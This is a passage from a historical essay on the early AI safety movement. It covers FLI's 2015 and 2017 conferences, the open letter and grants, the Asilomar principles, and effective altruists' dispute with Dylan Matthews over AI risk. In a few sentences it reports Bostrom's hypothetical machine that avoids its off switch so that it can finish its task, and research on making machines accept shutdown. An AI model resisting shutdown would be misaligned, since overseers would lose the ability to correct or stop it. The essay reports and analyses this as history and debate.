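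Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, didn't think "human-level intelligence" meant anything precise, since people's abilities are less general than they like to believe. He expected machines to lack the instincts that make people harm one another, and he saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. Both thought that research might stall for years or decades.

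Bostrom's machine avoids the off switch because it can't finish its task once it is off, so LeCun's remark about self-preservation doesn't answer him. Ng's objection is stronger. If human-level AI is very far away, nobody knows what the systems will look like, and early safety research could easily be useless. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that the change would be so large that it was irresponsible to wait until people needed the answers. But Legg also called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", and Ng was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to do it himself.

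The panellists all expected AI to improve in small steps, without the single dramatic "event" described in newspaper stories. Even those who wanted safety research to start at once expected a more gradual change than the fast transition Bostrom described.

### Three days in San Juan

FLI held its first conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The money and organisational support came from Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University institute that Tallinn had co-founded. These backers were already worried about AI, but they shared the planning with people in the field. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific committee worked in AI, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, whose panel had recorded general scepticism about the dangers six years earlier.

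The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people in the caption to its group photograph. All three founders of DeepMind attended, along with both founders of the AI start-up Vicarious, several Google researchers, Google's chief lawyer and Musk. The university researchers included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Economists, lawyers and philosophers also attended.

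Ten of the 79 participants worked at MIRI or FHI, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Toby Ord. GiveWell's Howie Lempel, who was on leave from law school and investigating catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, also came. So did Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, describes Anders as a member of the effective altruism movement and says that many of its members were deeply interested in AI. Ord's entry describes his research on population ethics but doesn't mention Giving What We Can, and the booklet doesn't mention effective altruists' support for mosquito nets.

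One of the five sessions at the Puerto Rico conference was about superintelligence. The meeting opened with an overview, then moved to jobs and the economy, and spent the next morning on how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers asked that morning's speakers to leave questions about machines' goals for the late-afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks, and Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel. They discussed whether anyone could contain a superintelligent machine, whether "friendly AI" was feasible, and what people could do in advance to make a good outcome more likely. The last morning was about law and ethics, including who should pay when a driverless car kills someone.

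FLI kept journalists out, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. The stated purpose was to allow candid and constructive discussion. The precaution was reasonable, given how newspapers could treat the subject. The Christian Science Monitor, for example, titled an article about Musk's later gift to FLI *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. A professor worried about their reputation might well prefer to discuss superintelligence in private. But the rule also makes it hard to find out who, if anyone, changed their mind in San Juan. Many speakers let FLI post their slides, but these show only what the speakers planned to argue, not how others responded.

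### An open letter that almost anyone could sign

A week later, on 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a public statement. AAAI's magazine later printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

The signers observed that AI was making steady progress and would probably have a growing effect on society. They thought the benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They wrote that the field had until then mostly worked on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They thought this research was timely and could begin immediately.

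The letter contains nothing about superintelligence, extinction or an intelligence explosion, and no date for human-level AI. The signers warned only of "pitfalls", which they did not describe. They proposed no laws and didn't ask anyone to slow down. A separate research agenda, attached to the letter, did cover long-term control of AI, along with driverless cars, weapons and jobs.

Someone who thought Bostrom was completely wrong could therefore sign in good conscience. Yudkowsky signed, and LeCun was among the first dozen signatories. Eleven months later, at the December debate, LeCun said he could think of no reason to give machines an instinct for self-preservation. His positions were consistent, because a person can want AI to do what people intend and also think it will never threaten anyone's survival.

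The total number of signatures is even weaker evidence about researchers. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, and they described themselves as artists, filmmakers, students and physicists as well as computer scientists.

Horvitz and Selman's panel had seen no need for urgent action, but both men were among the first four signers of a letter that called safety research "both important and timely". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in deep learning, also signed. A graduate student who wanted to work on safety could now show a supervisor the list of signers. None of them had endorsed Bostrom's thesis, but they had stopped treating the whole subject as embarrassing, which probably helped the people trying to build a research field more than an endorsement would have.

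### Musk's gift and the competition for it

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Siegel reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) that Musk gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Kumar also credits the researchers' agreement in FLI's later account of the programme, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). That can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had been warning about AI since the previous summer, advised CSER, spoke in San Juan and signed the letter himself. The signatures more likely gave him a good occasion to do something he already wanted to do.

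The claim also became stronger as others repeated it. The researchers had asked for AI that does what people want, and Musk described this as agreement that "AI safety" was important. Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* then listed Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as believers in an existential threat, and in the next sentence mentioned the letter and its "dozens of big names in AI". A reader could easily conclude that the big names believed in the threat too.

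The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded work whose purpose was to make AI more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", but applicants could also propose work on a present-day problem if solving it looked like a first step towards that goal. Research teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a new centre for AI policy could ask for up to about $1.5 million. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. It wanted projects that ordinary science funders would probably turn down as too speculative or too far from the mainstream. Applicants didn't need to have published on the subject.

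| Date in 2015 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Short first proposals due; about 300 arrive |
| Late March | FLI invites roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals |
| 17 May | Full proposals due, at up to 15 pages (20 for a centre) |
| Late June | A panel makes the final choices after outside experts have reviewed the proposals |
| 1 July | FLI announces 37 projects, worth about $7 million |

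Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that the applicants asked for about $100 million in total. About one in eight succeeded. So many proposals at such short notice suggest that plenty of academics would work on the subject if someone paid them, though they may not have been worried about it. Applying for money is in one respect weaker evidence of belief than signing, because the signer gets nothing.

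Three of the winning projects tried to teach machines what people want by having them observe what people do. The main technique was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a goal and rewards the system for behaviour that serves it. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and works back to the goal. For example, a system that observes someone throwing darts might infer that the person is aiming at the bullseye. But people often act against their own values, so a machine could predict their behaviour very well and still get their values wrong.

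A related idea, which bears directly on Bostrom's argument, is that a machine unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because they may know something it doesn't. The blogger Scott Alexander reported from FLI's next conference that technical researchers thought this possible, but only by rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

Other grants covered a wide range of topics. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, while Dietterich worked on systems that notice when they are in situations their designers did not foresee. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president, wanted AI to explain its decisions to people. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study human control of autonomous weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. AI Impacts, a forecasting project at MIRI,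 received one of the smaller grants, $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the money to help pay for one part-time researcher.

The biggest award, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre that FHI and CSER would run together. The grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). About a fifth of the total funding went to these two institutes, which had been concerned with existential risk since they were founded.

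### Open Philanthropy fills the gap

The Open Philanthropy Project, which named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, had followed the competition in case good proposals went unfunded. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the project. They decided that $6 million would not be enough, and around May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its staff attended the panel's final meeting in June, focused on the proposals near the cut-off, and settled on $1,186,000, which paid for every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

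GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the reasons for the grant. The competition was the first to openly offer mainstream academics money for AI safety. Open Philanthropy wanted them to find it worth their time, since good researchers might lose interest in the field if their proposals failed for lack of funds.

Musk's donation had to be spread evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. If the panel chose one-year projects, the first year's money would run out while the later years' money was left unassigned. Lempel helped rearrange about ten budgets, and Open Philanthropy's grant covered some of the shorter projects.

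The grant also gave Open Philanthropy a say in which proposals were funded. Amodei joined the review panel and, in the first round, argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed otherwise. Ten advanced, and four eventually received grants.

Two years later, in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the staff tried to assess what difference their grant had made. About eight of the 37 projects had not been set to receive funding when Open Philanthropy decided to make the grant. Six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well, though some might have been funded anyway if FLI had cut other grants. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time.

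The staff acknowledged that they had found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimates had led them to expect. FLI had told finalists that smaller requests were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps for that reason. The staff also noted that deep learning, the approach behind most of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

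They also disclosed many personal ties. Daniel Dewey of FHI helped run the competition and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Beckstead was a trustee of CEA, which submitted two proposals. MIRI also submitted two. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked at GiveWell, and its current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. These ties don't show that the panel chose badly, and GiveWell's account describes the choices as fair to both academics and the existing safety field. But eight of the grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism that would probably have done similar work without them, so the competition tested outside interest less thoroughly than one might assume from the total of 37 projects.

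By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become more worried that academics would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. The 2015 rules had made this fairly easy, because work on a present-day problem could qualify as a first step towards solving a long-term one.

The letter and the grants had some influence beyond the research FLI funded. An official at the National Science Foundation, a large US government funder of research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. After Russell pressed for it, the foundation included similar language about safety in one of its calls for proposals.

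### Asilomar and the 23 principles

FLI's second conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The grant winners presented their work for two days, and a larger meeting of two and a half days followed. The attendance list in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has 157 entries. Effective altruists were much more prominent than in San Juan. Karnofsky, William MacAskill, Ord and Carl Shulman all came, and Open Philanthropy was one of the sponsors. LeCun and Ng also came, so the people on the list can't all be assumed to have believed that AI posed an existential risk.

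The organisers wanted to know whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology. They collected existing reports on AI's risks and opportunities, condensed them into a draft set of principles, and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised draft and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. All participants then voted on every version, and the Future of Life Institute kept only those that at least 90 percent supported, as it explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

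Twenty-three principles made the final list. Eighteen cover research and present-day ethics, including privacy, the sharing of wealth and an arms race in autonomous weapons. One of these, on value alignment, says that highly autonomous systems should have goals that reliably match human values, so it also matters to people who fear superintelligence. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", deal with very powerful AI. The table paraphrases these five from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) and explains how a sceptic could accept each one.

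| Principle | What it asks for | How a sceptic could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | It requires no belief that AI will get anywhere near them |
| 20. Importance | Planning and care to match the profound change that advanced AI could bring | "Could" is a weak word |
| 21. Risks | Planning in proportion to expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | If the expected impact is close to zero, so is the planning |
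| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict controls on AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly | It applies only if someone builds such a system |
| 23. Common Good | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | It applies only if superintelligence is possible |

Principle 21 is the only one that mentions existential risk, and its wording allows very different readings. Someone who accepts Bostrom's estimates of the future population could read it as requiring more spending on AI safety than on almost anything else, while LeCun could read it as requiring none. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended, found it too ambiguous for a similar reason. In Stanford CIS's *Can We Properly Prepare For The Risks Of Superintelligent AI?*, Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent and pointed out that stakes so large "are going to break the formula every time".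 This is Pascal's mugging again, in a document that at least nine-tenths of the experts present had approved.

Some signers stated doubts, which FLI published. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the Capability Caution principle because he thought scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it suggested that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Weld had also signed the 2015 letter, but neither signature expressed support for Bostrom.

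Gizmodo reported that nearly 2,300 people endorsed the principles early on, including 880 AI or robotics researchers, and noted that nobody could enforce the principles. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) put the number of researchers at 1,797. Many researchers signed, but the share of the field that agreed is unknown because nobody recorded how many read the principles and declined to sign.

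The 90 percent vote has a different weakness. FLI chose the voters, so the result is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the invitation-only meeting helped promote concern for the far future, shut out the public and left the industry to set its own rules. Their figure of more than 1,000 participants is too high, but a smaller and more select meeting strengthens their complaint about exclusion.

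Scott Alexander, who attended as the author of a popular blog, described the meeting candidly in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and reported that some people rolled their eyes at them while others nearly came to blows. He wrote that the organisers had put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of a programme about jobs and weapons, so that everyone could tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. Prestigious people then called for an end to the taboo on safety research, and the audience applauded. Alexander thought this created a general impression that the field agreed the research was valuable, which was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

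He also repeated a story from one of the talks. A postdoctoral researcher had studied AI safety in secret for fear of what his professor would think, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. This is only one anecdote, and conference speakers tend to choose striking ones. But if many researchers were hiding their interest, the silence that had impressed Karnofsky in 2012 made the field look less interested than it was. The signatures later had the opposite effect, exaggerating how worried researchers were.

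## The EA Global conferences and the dispute of 2015

Seven months after the San Juan meeting, Musk and Bostrom appeared together again, this time at effective altruism's annual conference. Many effective altruists had joined the movement to fight malaria or factory farming. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who admired that work, left the conference worried that computer scientists were taking over the movement, and he wrote an article about it. Effective altruists were still responding to the article that December, and in 2026 Matthews said he had been wrong.

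### From a house in California to Google's campus

About 60 people spent a week together in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013 for Leverage Research's first Effective Altruism Summit. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the opening day, according to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1*, and MIRI was the only one that worked chiefly on AI. But two of the four keynote speakers named in the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, were among MIRI's three largest donors that year. The others were Peter Singer and Holden Karnofsky.

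In 2014 Leverage ran a similar six-day retreat, followed by a bigger weekend summit on 2 and 3 August. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), the invitation posted on LessWrong, said that rationality and the reduction of existential risk were part of effective altruism "more than ever". This was partly a sales pitch, since LessWrong's readers cared about both. But Good Done Right, an academic conference in Oxford that July, had a similar mix of speakers, including Bostrom, Beckstead and Rachel Glennerster, an economist who studies poverty programmes.

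CEA took over the conference in 2015, renamed it EA Global and planned it for three locations. The first and largest event ran from 31 July to 2 August at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California. HuffPost reported that more than 800 people applied and over 400 attended, about a fifth of them from outside the United States. The organisers expected around 300 more in Oxford and 100 in Melbourne later in August. They chose roughly equal numbers of committed members, looser supporters and people new to the movement.

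MIRI knew its presence might look odd. Its *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), posted a few hours before the Oxford conference opened, described MIRI's subject as a neglected corner of theoretical computer science and asked what kind of event would bring it together with a cash-transfer charity like GiveDirectly.

AI was a small part of the programme at Mountain View. *EA Global Videos* (Kaufman, 2015) lists 31 sessions. One was a panel on superintelligence, and two more concerned existential risk in general: Bostrom's talk "Astronomical Stakes" and a panel on how to make a difference to such risks. Global poverty and animal advocacy each had a session with three speakers. Most of the rest dealt with the movement itself, including how to run a local chapter, start a charity or choose a career.

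The count understates AI's prominence, though. HuffPost called the superintelligence panel the centrepiece of the weekend, and Musk was by far the most famous person on the programme. Three of the eight organisations in the first round of updates were MIRI, FHI and FLI. The location probably affected HuffPost's article too, and a journalist who had gone to Melbourne might have written a different one. MacAskill told HuffPost that ideas in the movement varied from place to place, and the article says the movement's interest in global catastrophic risk came from the Bay Area.

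### The panel with Musk

Daniel Dewey of FHI moderated the panel on 1 August, with Musk, Bostrom, Russell and MIRI's director, Nate Soares. In *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*, Dewey wrote that the panel would be about the relationship between effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI, and invited members to send in questions.

Several members wanted practical advice. One asked whether a technically able person who had decided that AI was the best cause should become a researcher or earn money and give it to MIRI or FLI. Another asked what the panellists were doing about the charity evaluators who still hesitated to recommend work on AI safety. Other questions were more sceptical or political. One member thought governments would want advanced AI for their armies, and asked whether it was time for an official international process on safety. Another asked why there was so little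 discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI development. Another objected that the world's AI researchers had not produced explosive progress, so a machine only as clever as all of them together would not obviously produce it either.

It is unclear which of these questions Dewey used. Kaufman's index marks the panel video as missing, and HuffPost quotes only Musk and Russell.

Musk called AI the biggest existential risk he could see, "by a fairly significant margin", and thought it was arriving much faster than people realised. He accused AI researchers of racing to create superintelligence without wondering what would happen if they succeeded. That was unfair to Russell, who by HuffPost's account had been studying the subject for thirteen years, and to the researchers who had spent three days on such questions in San Juan. Russell ended the panel by comparing AI to medicine. Doctors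 practise medicine to heal patients, and he wanted AI to mean building systems that benefit people, not just smart machines. LeCun, who had signed the open letter, could easily have agreed with Russell's statement but would have rejected Musk's.

### Matthews's article in Vox

Before the conference, Matthews knew effective altruists mainly as people who took well-paid jobs to give to global health charities. He had written about them in the Washington Post. He spoke on a panel about the media at Mountain View, and his article came out about a week later.

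Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) praised GiveWell for pushing donors to rely on evidence, and the effective altruism movement for taking factory farming seriously. But it expressed concern that the movement, which had begun with global poverty, was now "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI apocalypse. It reported that several people at the conference had called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

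He attributed the change to the movement's membership, which was very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry. He thought the movement's interests reflected its members' class position. "At the risk of overgeneralizing", he wrote, computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research.

Matthews also attacked the reasoning, in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints. When he doubted that anyone could reduce the risk from AI, people commonly replied that even a minuscule chance of success was worth more than any work on poverty, because 10⁵² future lives were at stake. He answered with a version of Pascal's mugging, in which a wizard announces that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell.

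Matthews objected that donors had to invent the probabilities. He made up two examples of what a $1,000 gift to MIRI might do.

| Assumed cut in the chance that AI kills everyone | Multiplied by 10⁵² lives |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10³⁵ lives saved, a brilliant donation |
| 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻¹³ lives saved, a miserable one |

He did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to say which figure was closer, and he thought the argument for giving to MIRI required knowing this.

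Two of Matthews's other complaints got less attention. He struggled to think of any response to AI risk except more AI research, which might make the disaster more likely. He also warned that too much "meta-charity", meaning work to expand and improve the movement, could make it very good at growing but not necessarily at helping people. Judging by Kaufman's list of sessions, this concern seems fair, perhaps fairer than the worry about AI.

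The article was a better report of what people said at Google than of what the movement did with its money. According to HuffPost, effective altruists moved $28 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014, about 17 times what MIRI raised in the year from March 2013. However, Matthews had described a trend, which one year's totals could not refute.

### The replies about probability

Ryan Carey, an effective altruist who took AI risk seriously, answered within days. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, he complained that Matthews had attacked an argument MIRI had disowned years before.

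Carey was right about MIRI, but Matthews had been describing what people told him at the conference, and one attendee confirmed in the comments under Carey's reply that people there did say such things. HuffPost also explained, in an admiring report, that AI safety research might do an extraordinary amount of good "even if the actual chance of catastrophe is low". Carey conceded that if the argument annoyed even EA Global attendees, people should probably stop using it.

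Carey's more important point was that uncertainty is no reason to choose an absurdly small probability. Matthews had briefly asked whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, whether AI might remain a mere tool, and how anyone would define a friendly machine. Carey replied that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050, that intelligence had given humans their power over other animals, and that a sufficiently powerful tool would let one person rule everybody else. He thought that if Matthews was merely unsure about these questions, his guesses should be closer to 50 percent than to 10⁻⁵⁰.

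That is reasonable for the question of whether AI is dangerous, but less so for the chance that $1,000 prevents a disaster. In the invented example, $100 million of research lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If every dollar is equally effective, a gift of $1,000 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰. This is ten million times the larger of Matthews's two figures, so Carey's conclusion holds on these numbers. But the 1 in 100,000 was a guess, and Carey did little to justify it.

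He borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, who worked at CEA. A volunteer on an American presidential campaign has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, yet nobody calls volunteering a case of Pascal's mugging. This shows that a small chance of a large benefit can be an ordinary reason to act. However, people can estimate a volunteer's chances from past elections, and there are no past superintelligences on which to base a similar estimate.

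Scott Alexander went after the smaller of the two numbers. Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), asked readers to imagine a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then covers his corpse, with a headline about a perfect tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders in the presidential election, and the lottery ticket in his pocket turns out to have won for the second time in a row. Alexander put a rough probability on each event:

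| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado picks him up in a given second | 10⁻¹² |
| A meteorite hits him | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The election is Trump against Sanders | 10⁻⁴ |
| It ends in a tie | 10⁻² |
| He wins the lottery twice running | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| All of them together | 10⁻⁶⁵ |

Alexander wrote that anyone who thinks a donation has a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working must think it ten times less likely to save the world than this story is to come true. "Nothing is ever 10^-66", he concluded, "and you should never use that number." He had miscounted. Matthews's figure was 10⁻⁶⁵, as Matthews's own multiplication shows, so the donation would be as likely to save the world as the story is to come true, which doesn't weaken the joke.

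Alexander advised checking invented numbers against intuition, because even rough numbers can settle a question. His example was an 80,000 Hours estimate that a typical doctor in a rich country adds four years of healthy life to the world each year by treating patients, but could add 300 by giving $15,000 to the best charities. Even if the first figure were too low by a factor of fifty, the donation would still do more good. Alexander's own intuitions were fallible. He put the chance of a race between Trump and Sanders at one in ten thousand, but Trump became the Republican nominee within a year.

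Even if all this is right, the problem of the wizard remains. At GiveWell's figure of roughly $3,400 to save a child's life, $1,000 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.3 lives. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, the same $1,000 given to MIRI does more good as long as it lowers the risk by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. Alexander's story makes it hard to defend any estimate below that, so the gift to MIRI comes out ahead. But it is just as hard to defend such a small probability for the wizard's claim, so the same reasoning favors giving him his $10. Alexander did say that the AI risk movement did not depend on this argument. He had shown that Matthews's probability was unreasonable, but not that it made sense to multiply it by 10⁵².

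Both replies also considered only whether a donation's benefit was small or large. A donation could instead make matters worse, and multiplying that negative effect by 10⁵² gives an astronomical harm. Carey did address Matthews's suggestion that safety research might backfire. He wrote that people worried about AI also worked on forecasting, strategy and politics, and that the technical researchers wanted safety to advance faster than raw capability. He thought it would be odd if every one of these approaches raised the risk.

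### The replies about the movement

Matthews's remark about computer science majors annoyed people for longer than his arithmetic did. In December, Wiblin's *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015) objected that the first people to worry had mostly been mathematicians, philosophers and researchers who worked across several fields. Wiblin had been studying genetics and economics. The piece added that computer scientists had, if anything, been slower to worry, and that the belief did little to flatter those who held it, since most of the early worriers thought they were unqualified to help and some became despondent.

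He added that a critic cannot dismiss computer scientists as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant, because then no one's opinion could count as evidence for the worry. That is a good point, but Wiblin's history is weaker, because he gave no figures and relied on people he knew. He was also describing the people who first had the idea, whereas Matthews was describing those who gathered on a Google campus in 2015. The idea may have spread among programmers for reasons that had little to do with its originators.

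CEA's staff were more conciliatory. Two of them wrote on the movement's forum that effective altruism was a big tent, and that people focused on AI were a minority in it. The movement's first survey, in 2014, did find that global poverty was the most popular cause. The two staff members also pointed out that Jacquelline Fuller, who ran Google's philanthropy, had spoken just before the superintelligence panel. They accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse.

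In response to the phrase "rounding error", they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty, and argued that better health and education now would also benefit later generations. This was decent and probably wise, but it did not address the calculation behind the phrase. Someone who believes AI research does billions of times more good than mosquito nets can speak politely about nets and still think every dollar spent on them is a mistake. Even with a broad welcome, CEA still had to decide how to divide its own attention and whom to put on the main stage.

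Kaufman, who had spoken on global poverty at the conference, wrote for people outside the movement. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he imagined a reader who thought money spent on preventing "death-by-evil-robots" was wasted, and argued that even this reader had no good reason to warn others away from effective altruism. Alexander also wanted the movement to include both sides. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities concerned with existential risk, and admitted he couldn't justify the figure. He worried that Matthews's objections to funding work on AI risk would apply equally well to Matthews's own favourite cause, animals, since many people find it bizarre to worry about chickens while human families are struggling.

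### Berkeley and San Francisco

The conferences kept growing after the article. In August 2016 EA Global moved to Berkeley, where 1,052 people attended. The *EA Newsletter* (2016) called it the largest gathering of effective altruists to date. Attendance exceeded the combined total expected for the previous year's three conferences. Cari Tuna, whose foundation was by then funding AI safety research, appeared on stage with MacAskill. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), four people from FLI attended, and Tegmark prepared a guide to common myths about advanced AI for his talk.

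The 2015 conference had been on the record, but Matthews later wrote that the organisers restricted reporting at every subsequent event because of him. Effective altruists now had a reason to be careful with journalists, as FLI had in San Juan, but a movement that asked the public for money had more to lose from secrecy than a scientific meeting did.

Alexander still published a long account of the 2017 conference in San Francisco, *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017). The conference's official theme was "Doing Good Together", and he describes a sober programme in which GiveWell's analysts explain how they had directed $260 million, mostly to charities fighting malaria and parasites, and career advisers coach one student after another.

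The conversations between sessions were stranger. Alexander met people who wanted to relieve the suffering of wild animals, people who hoped to redesign human consciousness so that everyone would be happy all the time, and people who worried that fundamental particles might suffer. He does not include researchers afraid of AI among these oddities. He may have left them out because his readers had already heard plenty about AI, or because a cause funded by Open Philanthropy no longer seemed odd enough to mention.

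In his closing speech MacAskill, whom Alexander called the movement's unofficial leader, urged the audience to "keep EA weird" and gave examples of bizarre ideas that the mainstream had later accepted. The slide behind him showed a photograph of Yudkowsky. Two years earlier CEA's staff had answered Matthews by stressing that the AI people were a minority, but MacAskill was now presenting the best known of them as someone to be proud of.

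Alexander also doubted that the movement had two camps. In his account, someone would give a talk on curing river blindness in Nigeria and later turn out to worry about synthetic organisms taking over the ecosystem. If that was typical, Matthews was wrong to picture people concerned about AI pushing out those concerned about poverty, because many people cared about both. They still had to choose which cause to work on and where to give each dollar.

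### Matthews changes his mind

In April 2026, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong in 2015. By then he had left journalism for Coefficient Giving, formerly the Open Philanthropy Project. His job there gives him an interest in the question but doesn't make his account of the facts less accurate.

He remembered talking to three people at Google. Chris Olah, who was doing AI work there, later more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then writing a doctorate in philosophy, became responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, was on a conference panel about life as an effective altruist. Shlegeris later founded Redwood Research, which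 works on technical AI safety. Neither Askell nor Shlegeris was yet working full time on AI safety in 2015.

Matthews said he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society, and that preparing for it could be one of the most important things to do with a career. He did not say he should have adopted these people's exact views, which differed from one another then and still do. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it, and banks and insurers would be preparing. He had also been prejudiced against anything that seemed like futurism.

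His memory of the silence is not quite right, since FLI had published its open letter seven months before the conference. But the letter did not warn of extinction.

The people who worried about AI early were right that it would matter enormously. Matthews added more recent examples, such as forecasts from the end of 2024 that proved very accurate about AI in 2025, and he now trusts this community's predictions much more than he did. All these successes concern how fast AI would improve and how much companies would spend on it. Someone can predict both very well and still be wrong about whether AI will act against people or how to prevent it. Olah, Askell and Shlegeris are also three of more than 400 people, and Matthews naturally remembered the ones who became important.

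A few months later, the blogger henryaj made a harsher objection. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* accepts that Matthews was wrong about the technology, but argues that effective altruists who foresaw it may have helped bring it about. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent it to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The other example is scaling laws, which let developers predict how much better a model will get with more computing power. According to henryaj, a small group of effective altruists worked these out early, which made it much less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

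The post compares them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb and at first tried to keep the idea quiet. Amodei did more or less the opposite. At OpenAI he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer to train one language model, though many colleagues doubted it would work. He later left to found Anthropic. Musk complained at the 2015 conference about researchers racing towards superintelligence, and co-founded OpenAI four months later.

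henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. Other companies had the money and the researchers, and the training method that made chatbots popular may also have made them safer. Still, the objection is close to one that Matthews made in a single sentence in 2015 and did not return to in 2026. Carey had answered that it would be odd if every approach to AI safety increased the danger, but a single technique that sped up AI by several years could outweigh a great deal of useful work on the others. Matthews's essay gives no way to tell whether that happened, because in it he judges his old acquaintances by how much influence they gained.

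## How the Open Philanthropy Project changed its mind

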